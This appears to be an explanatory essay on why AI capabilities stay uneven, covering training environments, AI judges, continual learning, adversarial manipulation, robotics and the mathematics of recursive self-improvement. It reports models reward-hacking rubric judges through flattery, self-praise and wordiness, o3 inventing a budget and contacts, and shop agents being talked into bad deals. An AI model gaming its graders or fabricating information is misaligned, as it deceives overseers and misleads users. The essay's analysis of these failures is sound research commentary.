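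On this evidence, Wang and Patel are largely right about narrow training, because practice at one job does little for distant ones. Amodei's case for broad training has some support, but the gains are modest and were mostly measured in models far smaller than the leading ones. None of the experiments shows how well a leading model handles an unfamiliar profession after training on thousands of varied jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI may well know from internal tests, and a public result would do more to settle the argument than their purchases do.

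### AI that builds its own practice

Covering many tasks would take much less human work if AI could build the environments, and it already does most of the building for simple ones. Yu and colleagues started from 682 public documents explaining how to do particular jobs and descriptions of 801 software services. One AI agent looked up documentation and data, another built the databases, and a coding agent wrote and tested any missing tools. The system then linked services that deal with the same kinds of things, such as flights, hotels and restaurants, which all involve people and cities.

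The records also have to agree with one another, because a task makes no sense if a hotel has one address in the booking service and another on the map. After resolving such conflicts, the system carried out a reference solution and wrote rules for checking the result. It tested the rules on deliberately wrong solutions, such as ones with a step missing. Finally, AI agents attempted each task five times, and the researchers kept only the tasks where at least two attempts succeeded. When they examined a sample of 100 finished tasks, every reference solution ran and passed its checks.

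Once the system had built enough environments to reuse, the number of tokens needed to build each candidate task fell to about 4,000. At $50 per million tokens, that is 20 cents, a thousandth of what developers pay for a cheap human-made task. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because some candidates fail the later checks and the human-made tasks are often harder. But if AI could build useful tasks at close to this price, developers could afford even 18.8 million of them.

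Having many practice tasks doesn't by itself make them useful. Hugging Face's *Environments* lists a collection called Agent World Model, with 1,000 artificial environments and 10,000 tasks. Yu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on environments from that project, and on four outside benchmarks it never scored higher than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are useless because people have AI quickly build buggy imitations.

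An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also mostly dismisses the idea that better RL environments will push progress above its existing trend. But that trend is fast enough that, if it continues for three years, AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

People still decide which work is worth practising, notice what leading models get wrong, and judge whether a failure comes from the model or the grader. Mechanize expects AI to take over more of this. For now, its engineers have to read many attempts at each task and explain why leading models fail.

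This judgement is hardest to automate for the tasks that would most improve the strongest models. Yu and colleagues require two out of five attempts at a task to succeed, which is a good way to remove broken tasks but also removes any task that the agents attempting it can't do. The method therefore suits training small models on work that stronger ones have already mastered. To close a gap in the strongest models, a developer needs tasks that they nearly always fail. When every attempt fails, it is difficult to tell a hard task from an impossible one. The usual solution is to have a second human expert try the task without seeing the answer.

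AI can get around this problem when a task is easier to set than to solve. An agent could plant a subtle error in a correct set of accounts and have another model look for it. Because the error is already on record, the answer can be checked even if the exercise is too hard for either model to solve reliably. This doesn't work for a sales proposal, because neither agent starts with the right answer. The only way to find out what would persuade a client may be to send proposals to real clients.

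## Which tasks resist training, and why?

A task resists training when nobody can quickly tell how well a model did it, when the necessary background isn't written down, or when the model can't practise it often enough. Better engineering is already weakening some of these obstacles. Slow feedback may be the hardest to overcome, because it can take years to find out whether a five-year business plan was any good.

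In her October 2025 talk, Toner gave four reasons why AI's abilities may stay uneven. Results may be hard to check, the relevant context may not fit into text, other people may be trying to make the system fail, and the work may need a body. In One Useful Thing, Mollick stresses a fifth reason, that models don't learn anything lasting from what they do.

### Results that are hard to check

Toner's examples include business strategy, event planning and choosing summer camps for children whose friends are all going to different ones. Choosing camps isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a scoring rule for it. Strategy is even harder to score, because the results take years to appear, depend partly on luck and don't show which decision was responsible.

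Suppose a good pricing strategy raises a company's yearly profit by 5%, while luck typically moves profit by 20% in either direction. To tell that strategy from an ordinary one with reasonable confidence, a researcher would have to try each for a year in about 128 similar companies. Reinforcement learning requires comparisons like this for thousands of attempts.

Simulated businesses keep some of these difficulties but run much faster. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model $1 million and a fictional software company to run for 500 simulated days. Research takes days or weeks to improve the product, and the damage from a mistake may appear only later, when customers cancel. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with, and every model did worse than a simple rule-based program. Results also varied widely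 between runs. In an earlier set of results, described in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, GPT-5.5 finished one run with $21.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two.

In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models ran a simulated import shop using real product listings from Alibaba. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and the best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. That strategy used only information available to the models, but its designers had also built the simulated market, so it sets a higher bar than an ordinary shopkeeper would. Both tests appeared before GPT-6 Astra.

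Event planning gives feedback within weeks, but each event happens only once. AI Digest, which runs AI Village, had models organise events in San Francisco in 2025 and 2026. According to its *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and a list of 93 contacts for the first event, which the agents then spent four days trying to find. The agents had hoped for 100 guests and got 23. *Village Echoes* (2026) describes much more careful preparation for the second event, though its account is an AI-written summary. One model caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers, and another tested the plans by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did.

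A grader that only counted guests would have rated the 2025 planning higher than the 2026 planning, even though it included invented contacts. The preparation in 2026 was better, but the models had an experienced human organiser from the first day, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

### Using AI as the judge

When no automatic check exists, developers can have a second model score the work against a rubric, as in the simulated computer-parts shop. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews this approach and cites work in which training on a mix of rubrics and automatic checks worked better than training on either alone.

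AI judges are also vulnerable to reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions and had three leading models check the judge's verdicts. With a weaker judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. In the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited rubric statements at the first check and 65% later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or mentioned the right topic without making the precise claim.

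Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Leading models chose the trained model's medical answer on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happens because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. On a rubric with ten equally weighted statements, nine about useful content and one about avoiding false claims, a short, correct answer that covers four of the content statements would score 5 out of 10. A longer answer that covers seven but includes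 a dangerous error would score 7.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks models learn, and notes that they are hard to detect.

Developers can reduce these problems by choosing and combining judges carefully. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubrics but five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. Averaging two judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. The model scored 0.364 when the researchers gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored attempts on which the two strongly disagreed.

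Limited expert time also constrains training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes asking specialists to explain, for a small sample, why one search query finds better documents than another. The researchers check the rubric built from these reasons against further expert verdicts, and an AI judge then applies it at scale. This lets the same amount of expert time support more training, but only where the experts broadly agree.

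### Writing and judgement

Good editors often disagree about which of two essays is better. Suppose two editors make the same choice 70% of the time, and a model's choices also match each editor's 70% of the time. The model then predicts each editor's choices as well as the other editor does. More training could make it match one editor more often, but mostly by teaching it that editor's taste.

Ignoring contested cases makes the training signal more reliable, but it may have a drawback for writing. Editors mostly agree about faults, such as a muddled sentence or a missing fact. A model trained only on cases where editors agree would get good at avoiding faults, but would get little reward for trying anything that some readers love and others dislike. This might help explain why competent AI work can seem bland. A guest at the 2026 AI Village event complained of its "generic AI creativity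 lab" style, though one remark is weak evidence.

Some faults are easy to correct once somebody measures them. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, training raised the average length of the model's answers from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. A length penalty cut the average to 1,815 without lowering the score. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an essay is worth reading. One candidate is the number of people who finish it, but a model could raise that number as easily with cliffhangers as with good prose.

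Practical judgement is different, because events may eventually settle a disagreement. Experts who argue about opening a second shop will know more a year after it opens. But they will see only how the chosen option turned out, and the rejected one might have done better. Training on past decisions has the same problem, and a model may also remember from pre-training how a famous decision ended.

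### Context that doesn't fit into text

A software project is already text, so a model can read all the parts that matter. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the finances of her research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward online portals, follow guidance that is kept in different places and sometimes out of date, know whom to ask for an exception, and stay on good terms with them. Toner told ChinaTalk that most jobs can't be reduced to a text file.

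This blocks training because a developer would have to copy the portals, the outdated guidance and the officials' habits, and the finished environment would be useful at only one university.

Better computer use has removed part of the obstacle, because a model that can use the actual portals doesn't need anyone to turn them into text. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for real working environments. The unwritten rules are a separate difficulty. A model could email the finance office to ask about them, as a new employee would, but it would then have to remember the answers and notice when they changed.

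*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation on a small scale. A model has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, in which some prices are in dollars and others in cents. It gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the table names change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The models often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

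### Learning on the job

A person doing that database work would normally get faster each week. In late 2025, Mollick noted in One Useful Thing that AI's memory had improved very little while its reading, math and reasoning had improved rapidly. He thinks the memory problem may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

An AI agent can learn from experience in two ways. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, *s* for notes and other information stored outside it, and *e* for its latest experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning as an update *U* that produces new versions of the first two:

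(*θ*<sub>new</sub>, *s*<sub>new</sub>) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

Changing *θ* can build experience into the model itself, but the same parameters support many skills, so improving one skill can damage others. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Most current agents therefore leave *θ* alone and add to *s* by saving notes or procedures to read later.

To measure how much this helps, Asawa and colleagues compared each system with a copy of itself that met every problem afresh. Their measure, gain, is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

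gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad reached 18.2%, and a more elaborate memory system called ACE reached 8.6%, although it cost more to run than any other system. Keeping the whole history in context works well until it no longer fits, and years in a job produce far more history than a few dozen database questions.

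*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary employment. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

These scores are low, but they don't show how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would score almost the same, completing about 24% of the tasks and passing about 46% of the assignments. Later assignments may be harder, though, and learning could be making up for the extra difficulty. Comparing the agent with a fresh copy at each stage would show how much it had learned.

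Remembering things within a single task looks more like a solvable engineering problem. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games once software preserved its earlier reasoning. Methods for making lasting changes to a model's parameters are at an earlier stage. *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 paper from Google Research, proposed giving models a "sleep" phase in which they would absorb new facts without forgetting old ones. If such a method worked reliably, it would also help with the problem of missing context, since a model could learn a university's unwritten rules by working there.

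### People who want the system to fail

Toner argues that AI will be much easier to use in some industries than in others, depending on whether it faces adversaries. A scientist who uses AI for research wants it to succeed, but an army's opponents, or hackers who find a company's AI agent on the open web, may work hard to make it fail.

Training is difficult here because opponents adapt. Developers can train a model to resist every trick they know, but an attacker will look for one they don't. The attacker also needs to succeed only once. If a model resists 99% of manipulation attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Because every copy of a model has the same parameters, a trick that works on one shop's agent will probably work on many others.

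Anthropic reports that in the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius became much better at finding products, setting profitable prices and completing sales when people dealt with it in good faith. But it was still eager to please, and employees who set out to exploit this often could. Anthropic had not trained a special model for shopkeeping or added new defences against such attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a hardened system would do. The agent in a similar trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom was also easy to manipulate, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

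There are some signs of progress. Toner said in 2025 that models were becoming somewhat harder to hack, though someone who put in the time could still do it. At the 2026 AI Village event, one model recognised two messages on a public wall as spam and another removed them, but these messages were much cruder than a customer's plausible story.

Developers can also limit the damage even if the model remains gullible. Ordinary software could block any sale below cost, whatever a customer had persuaded the agent to offer. Such limits are most useful when the owner can specify unacceptable actions in advance. They would help less in a negotiation, where the agent needs freedom to make concessions.

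### Work that needs a body

Toner points out that many people now define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do almost any cognitive task, though the term used to mean AI that could do everything a person can. The newer definition leaves out physical work, so AI that met it could still have very uneven abilities.

Practice is slower in the physical world. A robot that repeats a five-minute task around the clock gets 288 attempts a day, and people have to replace whatever it breaks. A developer can run thousands of attempts at a programming task at once. Simulation speeds up practice of some physical skills, such as walking, but it is less reliable for work that depends on how soft, slippery or tangled things behave.

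Robots do best when their surroundings or movements are predictable, as in factories where they weld the same car bodies all day. Some can also move around in public. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, Toner saw robots walking around everywhere and children petting four-legged ones. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but METR estimated in 2025 that AI was improving much more slowly at self-driving than at software or mathematics.

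The AI-run businesses of 2026 still relied on people for physical work. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how the idea grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. In Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, while people staff it. Luna has also reportedly made planning mistakes that a robot body would not have prevented. The retail consultancy McMillanDoolittle cites a report that the shop had lost about $13,000, partly because Luna scheduled too few staff at busy times and ordered too much of some products.

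Physical experience also matters for work that a person could do by video call. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds his own equipment and remakes parts that don't quite work. He once had an older colleague in Germany who could, in principle, have advised him remotely, so by a common definition that advice would count as cognitive work. But the advice drew on decades of handling equipment, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without such experience doing as well.

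Some laboratory work suits machines much better. In parts of materials science, automated equipment can mix a powder or liquid, measure properties such as its density or transparency, and try another recipe. The measurement serves as a score, so this research can give AI the same rapid feedback it gets from code. Physical tasks therefore vary widely in how strongly they resist training, even within one science.

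Failures that seem to come from an AI's lack of a body can come from poor perception instead. During the 2026 AI Village event, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera. One model called it a utility knife, another said it was cloth or a strap, and a third saw a blank white rectangle. Better vision might have been enough to identify the hanger, but the models would still have needed someone to do the shopping and collect the printing, as the human organiser did.

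### Which obstacles could engineering remove?

Awkward portals, lost notes and careless AI judges are engineering problems. Developers already have what they need to work on them, and can often test a solution within hours. But nobody knows whether a strategy will work or a chemical will behave as expected until someone tests it. With more computing power, AI can suggest more things to try, but it would still take a year to learn whether a customer renews a one-year contract.

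Slow feedback doesn't create a capability gap by itself, because it affects people too. A chief executive, for example, sees only a few strategies through to the end. If experienced people still have better judgement than models, one reason may be that they have higher sample efficiency, meaning they learn more from each case. Someone who expects better training methods to raise models' sample efficiency could therefore reasonably call even slow feedback an engineering problem, since a model that learned as much from ten cases as a person does would not need ten thousand.

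It is also unclear how far simulation can replace real-world experience in training. In *Business Arena*, a model can complete a whole trading period without waiting for real customers, and its final profit is easy to measure. Developers could therefore use such a market for training as well as testing. Pan and colleagues checked whether models could score well through neglect or by exploiting quirks of the simulator. They also trace profits and losses to particular decisions, which would make the feedback more useful. But a model would learn the rules of the simulated market, which real buyers may not follow.

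A developer could test this fairly directly by training one copy of a model in the simulated market, leaving another copy untrained, and giving each several small real shops to run for a year. If the trained copy earned clearly more, simulation could replace much of the slow feedback in this kind of business. If both did equally well, the trained copy's improvement in the simulator would have come mostly from learning the simulator's rules.

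## How could AI that does AI research close the remaining gaps?

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, it might fix weaknesses that people have not, such as models' inability to learn lasting lessons on the job. Each better model could then help build the next. Progress would speed up if each improvement increased research capacity faster than the next improvement became harder to find, and slow down otherwise. Recent estimates suggest that progress would speed up once AI did all the research, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments held it back.

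The argument has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. Better AI does it better.
3. The loop doesn't stall, because each round of improvement makes the next one possible at least as quickly.
4. The gains reach tasks outside AI research.

Even if such a self-improvement loop ran, AI might still be bad at choosing summer camps, because skill at AI research may not carry over to other work.

### From Good's machine to today's companies

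In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that the machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the passage.

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is already better than people at every kind of mental work, so no gaps in such work remain for it to close. Today's argument starts earlier, with a machine that is good at AI research but may be bad at many other things.

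The explosion is also less certain than Good thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process can't speed up. For example, a machine might design a better one in a year, but the better one might need ten years to design its successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes his description of a "seed AI", a system that understands and modifies itself, and his summary of its task as "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". He expected the benefits to begin only once the system had some general intelligence. Today's models work on AI less directly, by writing code, preparing data and running experiments, and most of this work goes into training a new model over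 several months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, estimates how much AI could speed up AI progress. In the scenario, an AI that codes better than any person makes progress five times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. One that surpasses people at all of AI research makes it 25 times as fast, and a vastly better one makes it 250 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress takes about a day and a half. All of this happens within 2027.

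Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is more cautious. It describes three possible futures. Progress could level off, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from scaling or because chips and electricity run short. AI could do most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Or AI could design and train its own successors as fast as the supply of computing power allows. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to level off and that the industry is probably heading for the future in which people still choose the directions. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the piece, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

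### When does the loop speed up?

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a fixed set of chips. Let *R* be all the research done so far, and suppose that

*A* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r* is the return on research. If all the research ever done doubles, *A* rises by 62% when *r* is 0.7, by 100% when *r* is 1, and by 130% when *r* is 1.2.

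Once AI does all the research, the rate of research is proportional to *A*. With suitable units,

d*R*/d*t* = *A* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

Each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers now do twice as much research in the same time. When *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, so it takes 1.78/2, or 89%, of the time the last one took. When *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

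| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| All ten doublings | 53 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

Growth is exponential when *r* is 1. Below 1, growth slows but never stops. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when *r* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. Nobody expects that to happen literally, because something outside the model, such as the physical limits of the chips, would have to end the acceleration.

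*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent recent case that *r* is above 1. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

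The two ends of that range lead to very different forecasts. In the simple model, progress becomes ten times as fast once *A* has grown by a factor of 10<sup>*r*/(*r*−1)</sup>. That means about 130-fold growth when *r* is 1.9, but million-fold growth when *r* is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At the lower end of the range, software would have to improve far more than it did in those seven years for progress to become ten times as fast, and the return on research could not fall along the way.

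Chan and colleagues accept that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. Computing power grew throughout the period the data cover. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on that growth, so some of the apparent return on research may come from more chips. *r* may also not stay constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that, without strong assumptions about how returns change, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

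### What the model leaves out

*A* is one aggregate number, so it doesn't show which tasks AI has become better at. If a model misreads clocks, doubling *A* could just mean that its developer can run twice as many copies with the same flaw. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth in a quantity like this as an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and treats it as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it expresses doubt that even unlimited computing power would make today's methods succeed at work whose quality nobody can cleanly score.

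Uneven abilities could also stall self-improvement. AI may speed up some research tasks enormously and others hardly at all. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI rapidly gets better at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. The remaining kinds would then be bottlenecks that limit the output of the whole process.

A formula known as Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

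overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If AI does 95% of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 17 times as fast. Even if AI did that 95% instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 20.

### Lambert's "lossy" loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks that AI is already improving itself but that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. In March 2026 he called this "lossy self-improvement" and predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that runaway self-improvement requires models to produce new models by themselves, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency.

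Lambert doubts that companies will fully automate AI research, because it takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power and people will go on arguing about who gets it. He thinks a company is very unlikely to give AI systems that much computing power to run experiments from start to finish without people. He says this slows progress only slightly, so his argument is more a reason to expect people to stay involved than to doubt rapid improvement. Competition may also change how much research companies are willing to hand over to AI. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

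Lambert's deeper objection to self-amplification is that AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's loss on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. An AI could therefore become excellent at lowering loss without becoming much better at designing its successor. When he was a doctoral student, there was similar excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, but he says it never changed how he worked.

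Part of this argument has weakened since March. Lambert said that nobody knew whether reducing loss further would have any economic value. In November OpenAI reported that a model with a much lower loss than GPT-4's had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That makes loss a more useful target than he feared, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI can balance the competing goals involved in building a leading model.

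Lambert says efficiency falls as a company adds more AI agents. A researcher with three or four agents on different parts of a problem gains a great deal. Some people can still gain more from 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. Lambert expects the final limits to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

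Anthropic's piece gives two answers to the argument from intuition. The first is that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. The second is that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people who spend nearly all their time setting directions can steer far more work than before.

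The reply is convincing about speed, but less so about lasting acceleration. If setting directions is 5% of the work and only people can do it, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 20 times. Two decades of research would then take one year, but after that the pace would depend on people again. The cap would be higher if large numbers of cheap experiments could make up for weaker judgement, and it would disappear if AI learned to set directions too. Anthropic thinks it might, since models also once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

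Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, examines the general problem of adding more researchers in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is a team of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double it in ten minutes, because some improvements have to come before others and each needs testing. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work usefully at once, but someone has to develop those tools first.

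In Trammell's analysis, the explosion predicted by the simple model still happens if the methods for dividing up research improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they improve more slowly than both, automation might raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

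New copies of an AI that does research can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. But identical copies share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually. He also proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

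### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, but sees no evidence that an explosion is coming. His objections include that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

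Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing, and the simple model supports this. If a fixed number of people did all the research, each doubling of *A* would take 1.78 times as long as the last one when *r* is 1.2. AI would have to raise research output by 78% per doubling to keep the pace steady, and by more than that to speed it up. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found the same pattern in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more researchers.

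Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. By their calculation, AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the actual figure has been about 9%. Over the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a gain of 9% a point makes research 5.6 times as productive, while 15% would make it about 16 times.

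On these figures, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to do so. Naam credits a model from the Elasticity Institute, where Cunningham and colleagues work, for his chart of the loop's strength, so the gap between his estimate and theirs shows how much such a model's results depend on its inputs. The 9% is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which people tend to overestimate. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

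Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration was doubtful when he made it in September 2026 and looks weaker now. Anthropic had already pointed out in June that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven. OpenAI's figures from November show that its pre-training loss has been falling much faster since early 2026. Neither trend proves that AI's own research caused the change, since larger computing budgets or better ideas from people could have had the same effect.

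### Experiments need computing power

Even a perfect AI researcher has to test its ideas, and tests use chips. Suppose a convincing test of a new training method takes 1% of the computing power of a full training run, and a company has enough for ten full runs a year. It can test up to 1,000 ideas a year, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million. A million researchers might choose better ideas, but they would compete with the experiments for the same chips. More chips would help, but new factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

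The smaller a useful experiment can be, the looser this limit is. If 0.01% of a full run were enough, the same company could test 100,000 ideas. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, improvements in software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do it, but for some methods, success in a small model is weak evidence of success in a large one.

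AI researchers restricted to small experiments could easily miss the most valuable ideas, or find them and be unable to tell how good they were. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that three widely used techniques that work at any scale together cut the computing power a small model needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 3.5. Techniques that pay off only at large scale have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

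Training time could also limit the pace, since full runs can take three months or more. In the simple model with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the thirteenth doubling takes three months and every later one takes less. To keep to that schedule, AI researchers would have to shorten training, get more than one doubling out of each run, or keep improving a finished model through post-training. Chan and colleagues mention shorter training and repeated post-training as possible workarounds, but say it is unclear how far they can go.

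*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't head towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed to go round the loop shrinks towards zero. The paper describes that as very unlikely. It describes a more plausible course in which growth speeds up as AI takes over from people, settles at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. This could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of change each year.

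### The assumptions that divide experts

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

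Some pictured AI multiplying the productivity of research by 10, then 100, then 1,000, and quickly overcoming each obstacle. Others agreed that AI would do more and more of the research, but thought the results would be too small to drive further growth, as when *r* is below 1. In a third picture, which follows Amdahl's law, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but can't invent new research programmes, so the speed of research still depends on people. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

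Each group can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted rapid improvement. Models are now much better at using computers, so the second group has done better on this example. But the first group can answer that AI has so far automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those tasks only means that AI will sooner reach the ones it can't do.

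Some evidence could still help show which picture is right. If people at AI companies keep moving into new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, the range of work is expanding. If managers give more of their chips to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, they presumably trust its judgement. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, while Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report such data to governments and outside auditors. These figures would allow much better estimates of *r* and of the limit set by computing power.

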